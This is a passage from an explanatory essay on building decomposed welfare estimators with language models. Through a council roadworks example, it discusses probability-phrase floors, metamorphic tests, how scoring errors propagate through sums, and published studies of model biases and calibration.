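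Their zero means "neither good nor bad", whereas the estimator's means "no different from the baseline". For most choices the two are interchangeable, because subtracting one life's time-sum from another's gives the same answer as adding the differences period by period. They stop being interchangeable when an action changes how long someone lives. If an action shortens a person's life by ten years that would have been at 5 above neutral, that person loses 50, and calculating this loss requires knowing where neutral is.

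### How probability words create a floor

In some systems, the model chooses a verbal label and code converts it into a number. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) has the model list uncertain factors and a few possible values for each, then label every value with one of six phrases, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Code converts the phrases into numbers using a fixed dictionary and rescales them to add up to 1.

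Suppose a dictionary assigns "very unlikely" the value 0.05. The patient in the water-main example loses 58,400 if the ambulance is seriously delayed. The table shows what happens to that harm when the true chance varies but the phrase stays the same.

| True chance of a delay | Correct contribution | Contribution at 0.05 | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | −2,920 | −2,920 | – |
| 1 in 100 | −584 | −2,920 | 5 times |
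| 1 in 1,000 | −58.4 | −2,920 | 50 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.584 | −2,920 | 5,000 times |

Suppose the council could pay a marshal to keep a lane open for ambulances, and this would cut the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The marshal would be worth about 583 on the welfare scale, but the system would put the value at zero because it labels both chances "very unlikely". Near the boundary between two phrases, the system exaggerates small differences instead. If "unlikely" stands for 0.2, a tiny change in the evidence can quadruple the estimated harm.

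Liu and colleagues tested their method on choosing which fruit to plant and which share to buy, with uncertain factors such as whether the price of apples would rise. Six phrases may be enough for those choices. In the fruit problems, replacing the model's forecasts with equal probabilities lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 60.0% to 58.3%, although Claude 3's fell further, from 40.8% to 32.5%. These results give little reason to think the phrases would be adequate for rare disasters.

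DeLLMa can produce probabilities below the floor by treating the factors as independent and multiplying their probabilities. Three "very unlikely" values, at 0.05 each, combine to 1 in 8,000. A council could split the ambulance delay into three steps in the same way: someone on the street needs an ambulance, the works block it, and the lost minutes cause lasting harm. But the errors also multiply. If each step were rated "very unlikely" but had a true chance of 0.01, the combined figure would be 125 times too high.

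Replacing the fixed number with a range has limited benefit. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) represents each phrase as a distribution, which better describes how people use words like "maybe". But V(a) is linear in each probability, so a distribution with a mean of 0.05 gives the same expected total as 0.05 itself. Distributions can show how uncertain the ranking is, but two outcomes with the same label still get the same distribution, even if one has a chance of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000.

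Asking for a number directly removes the dictionary, but the answers can still be coarse. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models random numbers from 0 to 100, asked for a phrase to match each, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. Across 150 trials, each model returned only 8 to 23 different numbers. The most consistent, GPT-5.5, was still off by 4.5 percentage points on average. The models also read "unlikely" and "improbable" as more probable than people do. All answers were whole percentages, and on that scale a chance of 1 in 100,000 must be either rounded to zero or overstated at least a thousandfold.

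Models' answers cluster on a few values even without any phrases. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had models label short texts and give a confidence level for each label. On one set of film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%.

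Merdjanovska and colleagues got finer confidence scores by averaging over all possible digits, weighting each by the probability the model had assigned to it. This produced at least 630 different values on each of four datasets. The new values separated right answers from wrong ones better, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. More decimal places are therefore necessary for probability sensitivity, but not sufficient.

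For rare events, it makes more sense to start from any existing records, such as an ambulance service's count of late arrivals, and to ask for probabilities as "1 in how many", with reference points at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

### Testing from the text to the total

If a unit test feeds the aggregator 2,000 people and then 4,000, the total will always double, by the distributive law. An informative test starts from the written description and runs every step, including enumeration and scoring. Nobody knows the correct total, but one can know how it should change when the description changes, and the test can check for that change. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

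| Change to the description | What should happen | A likely cause if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second person identical to the first | That person's contribution doubles | The score moved, or enumeration left out the copy |
| Split 30 nights into two periods of 15 | The total stays the same | The score depends on the length of the period in the prompt |
| Merge an overrun caused by rain with an identical one caused by a broken pump | The total stays the same | The merged probability is not the sum of the two |
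| Change 2,000 residents to 4,000 | The residents' contribution doubles | The score moved, or the system misread the count |
| Change a stated chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 | The outcome's contribution falls to a thousandth | The probabilities have a floor |

The splitting test catches a mistake that is easy to make in a prompt. Suppose the scorer takes the question to be about the whole period and answers −15 for thirty nights and −7.5 for fifteen. The code still multiplies each answer by the number of nights, which gives −450 for one thirty-night period and −225 for two fifteen-night periods, when the correct total is −15 in both cases.

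Probability words that stand for fixed numbers can fail the merging test. If two causes of an overrun are each rated "very unlikely", scored as 0.05, their probabilities add up to 0.1. When they are merged into one outcome, it may well be rated "very unlikely" too, and its score of 0.05 halves the expected harm.

The forecasting system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) uses a related check, that one event should not get two different probabilities at the same time. An easy way to apply it is to ask about the ambulance twice, in different words.

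Models don't always return the same score for the same prompt, so each version needs several runs. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty runs of each version give a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference between the averages. That is small enough to detect a move from −0.5 to −0.6.

It also helps to test more than one doubling. Across 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 residents, a plot of log harm against log number of residents should have a slope of 1. The slope for Marks and Vollberg's separate ratings of sums of money would have been far below 1.

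These tests check only consistency. A scorer that answered −1 to every question would pass all of them if the counts and probabilities were correct.

### A guarantee on whose scale?

If the list of actions includes "do nothing" with a total of zero, and the program picks the action with the highest total, the chosen action can never have a negative total. This guarantees that the system will not leave people worse off as measured on its own scale, but they could still be worse off in reality.

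*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) examines this problem in a theoretical model of a village with two genies, which represent two kinds of AI agent. One seeks approval. The other audits each wish for four kinds of harm (greed, ego, aggression and deceit), computes their weighted sum and takes the action with the lowest score. Refusing is always an option, so the action it takes never scores worse than refusing. But the villagers may weight the four harms differently. In the paper's example, they tell the genie that they value honesty above all, and it then grants greedy but honest wishes that leave the village poorer.

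For example, suppose an action reduces deceit by 2 and increases the harm from greed by 5. If the audit gives deceit a weight of 1 and greed a weight of 0.1, the audit's total is an improvement of 1.5, but villagers who give both a weight of 1 are worse off by 3.

Lewis-Sandy also derives when the guarantee carries over to the community. The derivation treats the audit's weights, the community's weights and the average reduction in harm as vectors. The community is safe if the angle between the two sets of weights, plus the angle between the audit's weights and the reduction, is at most 90 degrees. In the invented case the angles are about 39 and 74 degrees, which add up to more than 90. The proof assistant Lean has checked the algebra behind much of the paper, but the community's weights have to come from surveys, deliberation or people's choices.

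## Does it choose better than one overall judgement?

A direct test would have the same model judge the same cases twice, once overall and once in parts, and compare both sets of answers with an independent standard. No published experiment appears to do this for choices that affect the welfare of many people. One difficulty is that nobody can look up whether the night works or the day closure did more harm. Existing experiments test pieces of the design in settings where researchers could find or define a right answer.

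### When splitting a question helps people

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates on 10 factual problems. They randomly assigned each person either to estimate each quantity directly or to estimate several parts that multiply to give it. They measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is 2 for an answer that is twice or half the true value.

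| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, one estimate | Error ratio, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
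| Athletic shoes made per year (pairs) | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Men's trousers made per year (pairs) | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| World wheat harvest (bushels) | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or above, and worsened them for three of the four small ones. For the large quantities, dividing one error ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about four times, with a very wide spread. The article's figure of roughly twenty-fold is the median *difference* between the two ratios.

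Decomposition made estimates worse on the immigration question. People disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, and their errors tended to go in the same direction, so multiplying the parts compounded the errors. For example, two estimates that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that decomposition is worth trying when the answer is both extreme and uncertain, and that a single estimate is better otherwise.

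The council's problem looks like the kind where decomposition helps. Hardly anyone can intuitively judge 60,000 resident-nights of noise, but the numbers of residents and nights are easy to find out. The experiment gives much less reason to decompose a choice that affects two people for an afternoon. It also tested only multiplication, so it doesn't show whether adding up many outcomes and groups helps.

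### DeLLMa's fruit and shares

The closest experiment with language models is DeLLMa. The model lists the uncertain factors and rates their likelihood using the six probability phrases mentioned earlier in connection with rare disasters. Code then draws sample situations from those ratings and pairs each one with each available action, for example "plant pears, in a year of drought and high prices". The model ranks these pairs in batches of 32 by how well they serve the user's goal.

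Code converts the rankings into utilities with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that pair *i* ranks above pair *j* is

e^u(i) / (e^u(i) + e^u(j)).

It finds the values of u that best fit the rankings, averages them for each action, and picks the action with the highest average. Because the situations come up as often as the model's probabilities imply, this average is an estimate of expected utility.

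The user in these tests has one goal, to make money. A Californian farmer wants the fruit with the highest revenue the following year, or an investor wants the share with the highest return in December 2023. A fitted u reflects how reliably one situation ranks above others for that user. Like the ETHICS scores, it comes from rankings alone, so adding these numbers across residents and traders would be meaningless.

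Liu and colleagues built 120 farming problems and 120 share problems. With 64 sampled situations per action, DeLLMa running on GPT-4 chose the best fruit in 73.3% of the farming problems and the best share in 64.2% of the share problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in 33.3% and 35.0% from a single prompt, at a similar cost.

These gaps are large, but the sample is much smaller than it looks. The 120 fruit problems are all the possible choices between two or more of the same seven fruits, and they all depend on a single ranking from one year's prices and yields. Identifying the top-earning fruit would be enough to get 63 of them right, and identifying the top two would be enough for 94. DeLLMa got 88 right. Random guessing would get about 30% right, so o1-preview did barely better than chance, but one or two errors about the fruits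 could easily explain that. The share problems likewise use only seven shares in one month.

Liu and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of the method mattered. In these runs on the fruit problems, they drew only 16 situations per fruit and degraded the forecasting step in three ways:

| Version | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| All values equally likely | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
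| Too few factors | 55.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| Superfluous factors added | 56.7% | 35.8% | 45.8% |

Without its likelihood forecasts, GPT-4 lost only 2 to 5 points, while increasing the number of situations from 16 to 64 raised its score from 60.0% to 73.3%. Most of the benefit for GPT-4 therefore seems to have come from comparing many concrete situations side by side, and little from weighting them by likelihood. This weakens DeLLMa as evidence for explicit expected-value arithmetic. Claude 3, however, fell to about the level of guessing without its forecasts.

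One baseline comes close to isolating the effect of the outside arithmetic. It had GPT-4 list the unknown factors, judge how likely they were, and then decide, all in words. It did worse than DeLLMa, and when there were many fruits to choose from, the baselines often did worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues noticed that the baselines' choices tended to follow the sentiment of the market report in the prompt. Listing the considerations was evidently not enough, but because DeLLMa added both repeated ranking and outside arithmetic, the comparison can't separate their effects.

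All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones are much better at choices where the question states the odds. Marks and Vollberg gave gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5 a share-trading task, and both picked the option with the higher expected value at least 99% of the time in most conditions, with no outside arithmetic. DeLLMa's problems are harder because the model has to forecast the odds itself, but a 2024 result against o1-preview is weak evidence of how a 2026 model would handle them.

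### Should the model do the sum?

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, tested the step that the aggregator takes over. Their main subject is how to tax income when AI agents choose people's working hours. In a follow-up experiment, they asked five models to rank five or six possible working weeks from best to worst for the worker. The correct order came from a formula that the researchers had chosen:

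score = weekly income after tax − fatigue cost − 0.5 × weekly shortfall below basic needs

In one version of the task, the model saw the finished score for each week. In another it saw the formula and the figures to put into it. In the last it saw only the figures, with no indication of how much each should count. The table shows how often each model put the right week at the top. (Two replies were missing or unusable.)

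| Model | Scores shown | Formula given | Raw facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17 of 17 | 4 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Qwen-Plus | 18 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| All | 89 of 89 | 26 of 90 | 3 of 89 |

The drop from 89 to 3 does not measure the value of decomposition. With the scores shown, the models only had to find the largest number. The raw facts did not include the formula's rules that a dollar of unmet need counts for an extra 50 cents and that fatigue is subtracted dollar for dollar. Random picking would have got about 16 right, so the models given only those facts probably shared some other standard for what is good for a worker, and that standard might be better than the formula.

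Comparing the formula with the finished scores is useful because models given the formula knew the standard but had to do the arithmetic themselves. With the formula, four of the five models together got 8 out of 72 right, which is worse than guessing. The required format allowed at most two sentences of reasoning, which left little room for five or six calculations. Claude, the fifth model, got all 18 right under the same limit. Whether outside arithmetic improves accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model and on how much working it can show.

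The main experiment bears on a different design question, whether a model or code should pick an option once the totals exist. Zhang and colleagues showed models the score for every working week, but also told them they worked for a platform that earns more when people work more, and let them judge how to balance the two. Claude still chose the highest score in 711 of 720 runs, while Qwen did so in 496. The models were following instructions, so these departures aren't errors in the usual sense. But they show that other parts of the prompt can change the choice if a system gives its totals back to a model to write the recommendation. Having code select the highest total prevents this.

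Small models often fail at an even simpler calculation. Suppose offering a student support they didn't need counts as a loss of 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out counts as a loss of 1,000. Offering support has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of dropping out is above 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9%. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave problems like this to six open models with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply.

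Reasoning step by step cut this error to between 5% and 8% for three of the models, but the other three still made it in 15% to 50% of cases. Further training on worked solutions brought the three better models below 2% on problems in a form they had trained on. When the problem was described in an entirely new way, such as a bet when the training had used insurance, some trained models did worse than they had with step-by-step prompts before training. A line of code that compares the stated probability with 9% needs no training and makes no such errors if someone has entered the costs correctly.

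The same experiments support asking for probabilities separately. Yamin and colleagues asked models for a probability from the evidence alone, then asked again with the same evidence and a description of the payoffs. In direct prompting, the probabilities shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation would explain. A model that inflates the chance of a delayed ambulance because the consequences are terrible counts the severity twice, in the probability and in the welfare score.

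In another version, the researchers sometimes replaced one or both costs with irrelevant detail. Models that answered directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. A program stops and reports an error when a field is empty, but not if the scorer has filled the field with a guess.

All of these figures measure coherence. If a model estimates a student's chance of dropping out at 2% and the true chance is 40%, it can apply the rule perfectly and still leave the student without help.

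### When the parts and the choice disagree

Larger models have a milder version of the same problem. In the four medical tasks of *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers found the weights that best explained these choices, which represent how bad each model seemed to consider a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. These weights accounted for 61% to 82% of the choices made by GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. When the prompt included the model's own earlier probability estimate, the figure rose to between 85% and 100%.

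Writing the probability down made the choices more orderly, as expected from a decomposed design. But it also made the models more decisive and changed the costs that their choices implied. Showing the models one part of the problem affected how they handled another.

The researchers also asked the models directly how they weighed the different errors, and the general answers accounted for only 24% to 58% of the same models' decisions. A decomposed estimator gets its welfare scores by asking in much the same way, so even with perfect arithmetic it can recommend something the model would not have chosen. That doesn't make the recommendation worse, since a hospital might prefer the weights a model states to those implied by its habit of deferring, but someone still has to decide which to trust.

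In one case the separate answers are clearly the worse guide. When Marks and Vollberg used separate prompts to get ratings from gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, the ratings rose only as roughly the 0.2 power of the amount of money. If code used those ratings to compare an even chance of £12 with a certain 40 pence, it would score the gamble at 0.5 × 12^0.2, or about 0.82, and the 40 pence at 0.4^0.2, or about 0.83, so it would choose the 40 pence. When asked to choose directly, the same models almost always took a gamble if it had the higher expected value.

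Rating the amounts together largely fixes this. Even with the lowest power in that condition, 0.87, the code would choose the certain sum only if it exceeded about £5.40. But the example shows that decomposition can discard information that an overall comparison would have used. A scorer that sees one fragment at a time can't compare the two options, so it has only its general sense of what a 4 or a 40 means.

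A decomposed estimate also depends on the scorer's exchange rate between different goods, such as money and comfort. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) describes a test in which six models decided, on a user's behalf, whether to accept between €0.10 and €1,000 for putting up with an inconvenience. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek consistently accepted modest sums, while Claude and GPT-4o required considerably more. Two councils using the same formula but different scorers could therefore reach opposite decisions. They could at least see the disagreement in their scores, which they could not do if each had received only a recommendation.

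### Biases in moral advice

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, studied overall judgements on moral questions. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, in the first of four experiments they gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and 285 people in the United States. The dilemmas were realistic, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

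The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people. They also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice about the same situation. Both biases reappeared in a second experiment with reworded dilemmas and in a third based on everyday conflicts from Reddit.

A preference for inaction can be reasonable. Many people think that causing a harm is worse than allowing one, and a utilitarian sum leaves out that distinction. But Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, which makes this defence less convincing. There is no comparable defence for the bias towards "no".

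A decomposed estimator has some protection against both. The scorer doesn't answer a yes-or-no question about what to do, and the aggregator counts a harm the same whether it results from action or inaction. Still, the scorer might give a lower score to someone hurt by the council's action than to someone equally hurt by its inaction. The experiments didn't include a decomposed version, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

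In the fourth experiment, a version of Llama 3.1 tuned to be a chatbot had both biases, while the version without that tuning had neither. This is a reason for caution because the scorer in a decomposed system is usually a chatbot too, and its tuning may have affected its scores as well as its advice.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that some larger commercial models overreact to consequences, which complicates the picture of models as timid advisers. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, the researchers added that the user was causing severe harm. People's preferences shifted moderately, but some models reversed theirs completely. If one added detail can change an overall judgement that much, a method that limits each detail to its own term in a sum has some appeal. Tests of moral judgement are also fragile, though.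 In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers.

### Can a strong model do the sum itself?

The case for doing the arithmetic outside the model used to be simple. *Does Chat-GPT display ‘Scope Insensitivity’?*, an informal test from 2023, asked GPT-3.5 what share of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that cost each affected employee one day of work a week. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer for every problem that affected more than a quarter of the workforce. The answer hardly changed when the affected employees could not work at all, and asking the model to explain its reasoning didn't help. The answers did grow with the size of the problem when all the questions came in one chat, where the model could see its earlier replies.

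A strong model in late 2026 can write a program for the council's problem, run it and report the totals. On this view, a separate aggregator is unnecessary, and asking for an overall judgement is fine as long as the model has time to think and can run code.

This is right about the arithmetic. Claude got 18 out of 18 with almost no visible working, which suggests that the sums are no longer a serious obstacle for the better models. But a model that lists the people, scores them and multiplies the numbers has built a decomposed welfare estimator, as Squiggle AI does. The remaining disagreement is about whether a person should set the structure in advance or the model should set it afresh for each case.

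One advantage of letting the model decide is that it can change the formula to account for the forty-fifth night of noise being worse than the first, whereas a fixed program would keep multiplying. But it may also treat similar cases differently, and more reasoning does not reliably prevent that. In the medical tasks, GPT-5 made choices that fitted its inferred costs 75% of the time on its highest reasoning setting, compared with 82% on its minimal setting. It reached 100% only when the prompt gave it its own probability. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the two largest of four Qwen models were less swayed by context than the two smallest, but that a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was about three times as sensitive as one with 4 billion.

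For a single decision with clear quantities, a strong model that writes its own calculation probably loses little accuracy, and may gain some. Across repeated decisions, though, its calculations may be inconsistent. If the council ranks thirty streets for repair and the model writes a new formula for each, it might count the shops' staff on one street and only the owners on another. That difference would affect the ranking, and the council would have to read thirty formulas to find it.

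## How do errors in the scores travel through the sum?

A fixed formula treats thirty streets alike, but it multiplies the error in a score by the same large numbers as the score itself. The effect on the sum depends on whether the errors in different scores are independent or share a source.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

In the water-main example, the residents' score of −0.5 applies to 66,000 expected person-days (2,000 people for 30 nights, plus a one-in-ten chance of another 30). Suppose the scorer rated every resident separately, with independent random errors that had a standard deviation of 0.2. The errors would partly cancel, because the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Each resident's error would count for 33 expected days, so the error in the total would have a standard deviation of 33 × 0.2 × √2,000, or about 295. This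 is small compared with the difference of 8,416 between the two plans.

In practice the scorer answers once for the whole group, so the same error of 0.2 is multiplied by 66,000 and the standard deviation of the total becomes 13,200. Grouping avoids 1,999 questions, but it turns a random error into a shared one. Asking the question twenty times and averaging the answers would reduce the standard deviation to about 2,950, but only if the answers vary independently around the truth. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

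Scoring people separately also helps less than the square root suggests if the errors are even slightly related. When *n* scores have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent scores. With a correlation of only 0.01, 2,000 scores are worth about 95 independent ones, and no number of scores can be worth more than 100. One model reading 2,000 nearly identical prompts would probably make errors with a much higher correlation than that.

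Some evidence from people suggests that splitting a judgement reduces random error. In *Random error in additive decompositions of multiattribute utility*, Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991) worked out when it should do so for options with several attributes, such as jobs that differ in pay and location. In a later experiment, reported in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, Ravinder (1992) found that splitting measurably reduced random error, and that the number of attributes made no significant difference to it. Neither result gives much reassurance about shared error.

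### What a constant offset does

The simplest shared error is an offset, a constant *b* that the scorer adds to every score, as a scale with a misplaced zero does. Replacing u with u + b in the formula for the total gives

V(a) + b × E(a), where E(a) = Σₒ p(o | a) × Σᵢ Σₜ w(i) × d(t) × length(t).

E(a) is the action's exposure, which equals the expected number of person-periods if every weight and discount factor is 1. If two actions have equal exposures, an offset shifts their totals equally and their ranking doesn't change. Otherwise, the total for the action with the larger exposure shifts more, and the ranking reverses when the difference between the shifts exceeds the gap between the totals.

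The night works have an exposure of 66,000 person-days. The day closure has 6,000 for the traders and 73 for the patient (a 1% chance of 7,300 days), a total of 6,073. The order therefore reverses at an offset of 8,416 / (66,000 − 6,073), or about +0.14.

| Offset | Night works | Day closure | Less harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −49,500 | −26,102 | Day closure |
| 0 | −33,000 | −24,584 | Day closure |
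| +0.14 | −23,760 | −23,734 | Nearly level |
| +0.25 | −16,500 | −23,066 | Night works |

On the council's scale, 0.14 is about a seventh of a heavy cold. To someone checking the scores by eye, −0.36 for a resident and −3.86 for a trader would both look reasonable. An overall judgement can also be biased, but its bias enters once per option and doesn't grow with the number of people.

Offsets are most dangerous for people whom the action doesn't affect. Suppose the list for the night works included 20,000 townspeople who live too far away to hear anything. Their correct contribution is zero, but an offset of only +0.05 would add 30,000 over thirty nights and cancel most of the residents' harm. The code should assign these people a zero without running the scorer.

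If a scorer makes every score 30% too large, both totals grow by 30% and the ranking stays the same. The error becomes a problem when it is larger for one group than another, or when someone compares the total with a cost in money.

### Errors that multiply one another

Errors in the same direction compound when the code multiplies the scores, as they did in MacGregor and Armstrong's question about immigration. If the model overestimates the chance of a delayed ambulance, the severity of the disability and its duration by 20% each, the patient's contribution becomes 0.012 × 8,760 days × −9.6, or about −1,009 instead of −584, which overstates the harm by 73%. If the code instead added three losses that were each 20% too high, the total would be only 20% too high.

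The comparison with random error is exact in logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Suppose each of three factors is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. If all three errors are in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 8. MacGregor and Armstrong considered negatively correlated errors desirable because a factor that is too high can then offset one that is too low.

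Negative correlation is hard to arrange on purpose, but a council can reduce positive correlation by taking the factors from different sources. For example, it could take the probability from the ambulance service, the duration from hospital data and only the severity from the model.

### A measured case: rating depression

The closest real measurement of these effects comes from psychiatry. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, had 880 "raters" score 189 interviews. Each rater was one of 11 open models combined with a prompt wording, a choice of how much of the interview it read, an answer format and a rule for turning answers into a score. Most raters scored eight symptoms from 0 to 3 and added them up, and the rest estimated the total directly. Lin compared the results with the participants' own answers to a questionnaire on the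 same eight symptoms. A total of 10 or more out of 24 is the usual threshold for further assessment.

The summed scores depended more on which model scored the interview than on which participant was speaking. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance, and stable differences between participants accounted for 10.5%. In 86 new interviews, the figures were 26.2% and 13.0%.

Much of the practical disagreement came from offsets. Near the middle of the range, a model flagged about 13 more people per hundred for each extra point of average over-rating. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were almost equally good at ranking participants by severity. But in their typical configurations, Qwen would flag 24 people in a hundred and miss 14 of the 30 who should be flagged, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

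The study also compared adding up eight symptom ratings with asking for the total directly. In 8 of the 11 models, adding up the ratings gave higher totals relative to the questionnaire, although both methods ranked participants about equally well. An offset in each rating would produce this pattern. If every rating were a quarter of a point too high, the sum would be two points too high, enough to flag about 26 more people per hundred near the middle of the range. Lin did not test whether that was the cause, but the possibility is a concern for the council because it is adding up 66,000 person-days rather than eight symptoms.

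Consistency among the eight ratings was a poor check on their accuracy. The ratings usually agreed well with one another, but raters whose ratings agreed more were no more accurate than raters whose ratings agreed less. Lin's explanation is that a model can spread one general impression, right or wrong, over all eight answers, so the answers may not be separate evidence.

The models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning, so the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better. In the study, larger models ranked participants more accurately than smaller ones, but their scores were no better calibrated.

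### Whose hour counts for more?

A council that sets w to 1 for everyone does not guarantee equal treatment. The aggregator multiplies w by u, so if the scorer returns half the proper score for one group, the effect is the same as giving that group a weight of one half. The equal weights in the code would then be misleading.

Scores can differ in this way by country. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much money a user should accept for a one-hour delay to an appointment, and varied only the user's country. All five set the highest average price for Europeans, and four set the lowest for Africans. GLM-5.2's average was $6.30 for a European's hour and $1.10 for an African's.

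These are prices, so part of the gap may be reasonable. A dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and average income explained more than 80% of the differences between countries for two of the models. But a system that converted the prices to welfare at one fixed rate would count a European's hour almost six times as much. A scorer working directly on a welfare scale might not have this bias. This is easy to check by changing only the country in the prompt, and the code can leave the country out when it doesn't affect the harm.

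Models also disagree about how one kind of harm compares with another. In *Cash or Comfort?*, the price of an hour's wait ran from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If one model's prices were all higher by the same factor, the ranking of options would not change, but the ratios between prices differ too. For a painful shock at half of the user's tolerance, GPT-4o's price was about €149 and Claude's was €4.77. By GPT-4o's prices, the shock was as bad as 28 hours of waiting, while by Claude's it was less bad than half an hour. Mixtral refused the shock even for €1,000. Small changes of wording also moved the prices. Putting the request in the first person cut GPT-4o's price for the hour's wait from €5.32 to €2.49.

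The differences look worse when the outcomes involve lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to the choices. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues presented such exchange rates as part of a value system that emerges in large models.

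Later work makes that harder to believe. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, ran a smaller version of the experiment on five models, not including GPT-4o. They gave each model the same choices as a bare question and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes barely changed. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. Such an exchange rate depends on both the model and the prompt, so "ten for one" should not be read as GPT-4o's settled opinion.

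The council's decision reverses if a trader's day becomes about 35% worse relative to a resident's night. The type of document in which the question appeared shifted typical exchange rates by much more than that. Using one prompt for all the scores in a comparison prevents accidental differences between the options, but the resulting ratio may still be wrong.

### Finding the zero again

Anchors are the easiest remedy, but they are not enough. Lin's raters were given a label for every point on the symptom scale, from "not at all" to "nearly every day", and still had large offsets. When the letter A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by up to 85. Answers in digits ranked participants better than answers in letters, so a welfare scale should at least use numbers.

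The council can also have the scorer rate the baseline and subtract that score from the others. If an ordinary night on the street gets 0.2 and a night of roadworks gets −0.3, the difference is −0.5, and any constant offset cancels. The baseline prompt should describe an actual ordinary night, because a prompt that defines "no change" as zero and then asks about "no change" only tests whether the model can repeat the definition. If both scores have independent random errors of 0.2, subtracting them raises the error to about 0.28. Subtraction also doesn't correct the error if the scorer is too generous about bad nights but accurate about ordinary ones.

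Recalibration compares the scores with reports from real people. Lin used the questionnaires of 40 participants to reset each rater's threshold so that the rater flagged about the right share of them, then tested the new thresholds on everyone else. Among raters that had ranked the 40 reasonably well, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. Using 80 questionnaires instead of 40 left the disagreement at 20%, because the raters still disagreed about which people were worse off, and moving a threshold doesn't change how a rater ranks people.

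Corrections don't always carry over to new conditions. When Lin subtracted the offsets measured in the original interviews from scores on the new ones, the median share of people flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the correct 34%. Lin added the recalibration analyses after seeing the main results, so they are exploratory.

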